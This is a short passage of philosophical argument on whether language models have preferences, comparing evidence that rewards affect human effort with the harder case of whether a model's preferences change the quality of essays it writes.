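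A weak link between people's stated attitudes and their conduct is little reason to doubt that they have preferences, because there is plenty of other evidence that rewards affect human effort. *Artificial Effort* (2026), for example, describes offers of money as having a strong effect on human participants. The human case doesn't settle the question for language models, because it is still disputed whether preferences affect their effort at all.

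A woman who cares about the hospice may still sell no raffle tickets because she is tired or has to look after her children. A model has no obvious reason like these not to write a better essay, so it is harder to explain why a real preference would make no difference to the essay's quality.
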